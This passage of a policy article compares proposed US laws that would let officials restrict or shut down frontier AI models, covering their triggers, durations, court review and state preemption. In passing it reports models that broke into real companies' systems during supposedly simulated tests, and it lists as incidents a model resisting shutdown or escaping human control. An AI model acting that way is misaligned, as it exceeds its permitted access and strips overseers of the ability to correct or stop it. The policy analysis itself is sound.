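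Warner's bill would let the agency offer guidance but not refuse a release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes this as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Officials would have little to trade for favours, but a developer could release a model that had just failed the agency's tests. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that shows high performance at seriously dangerous tasks, or could be modified to do so. That would catch a cheap but dangerous model that a threshold based on computing power would miss, though it leaves more to judgement.

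The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after a listed incident. These incidents include a model resisting shutdown and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A bad test result would not be enough, so the bill would probably not have covered Amazon's discovery about Fable.

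Incidents during structured testing do not count, which could cause disputes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that broke into real companies' systems during what were supposed to be simulated tests. The definition of losing control is also loose, since it includes any case where a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but no reply within five days would count as a refusal.

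The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurred, if there were an "imminent" risk that a model would help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways. These include providing weapons help that is not publicly available, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful supervision and escaping human control. A model that turned out to be good at manipulating elections would not normally qualify.

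| Proposal | When officials could stop a model | How long an order could last | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | No power to block a release | – | – |
| Warner's July bill | No power to block a release | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a listed incident | No expiry date | Appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day periods | Generally only after a final order |
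| Senate negotiators' draft | When they judge a model unsafe | Not reported | Federal court |

An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to contain much more detail than the letter Anthropic received in June. It would describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any correction that would solve the problem. The developer could demand a hearing, see all the information the Secretary relied on and get a decision within 30 days of applying. The Secretary would also have to send the order to Congress within three days and publish it once it became final.

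The safeguards have gaps. A provisional order can last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore have imposed and lifted June's 18-day restriction on Fable before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for one, so the Secretary could avoid the requirement by publishing none. The department's technical chief is consulted but has no veto, and the department would run the hearing itself.

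The bill would also bar any official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is probably its most useful protection against political capture, since it would stop the government from avoiding the bill's rules by sending another export letter. But officials might give a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping a model away from Chinese intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

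Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them. This would protect small companies as training gets cheaper, but officials couldn't extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with less computing power unless Congress changed the law.

The Senate negotiators' draft comes closest to a licence, with a blocking power like the one Anthropic has asked for. Stan reports that the draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. The discretion it would create depends mainly on its definition of "unsafe". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes well beyond licensing. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would leave officials no power to approve a superintelligent system, however safe it appeared.

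None of the federal proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced, went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). That day Warner tried to pass a separate measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will die and have to be reintroduced.

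The next Congress will also have to decide what happens to state laws. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft from June closely followed state laws on safety plans, so developers might notice little change at first. A single set of rules would be more consistent and cheaper to follow than separate state laws.

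But separate state regulators offer some protection against capture, because a company that had won over the Commerce Department would still have to deal with California. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to let states go beyond federal rules. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial substitute by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. But the attorneys general could not sue while the federal government was pursuing the same violation, so a friendly administration could delay them by suing first.
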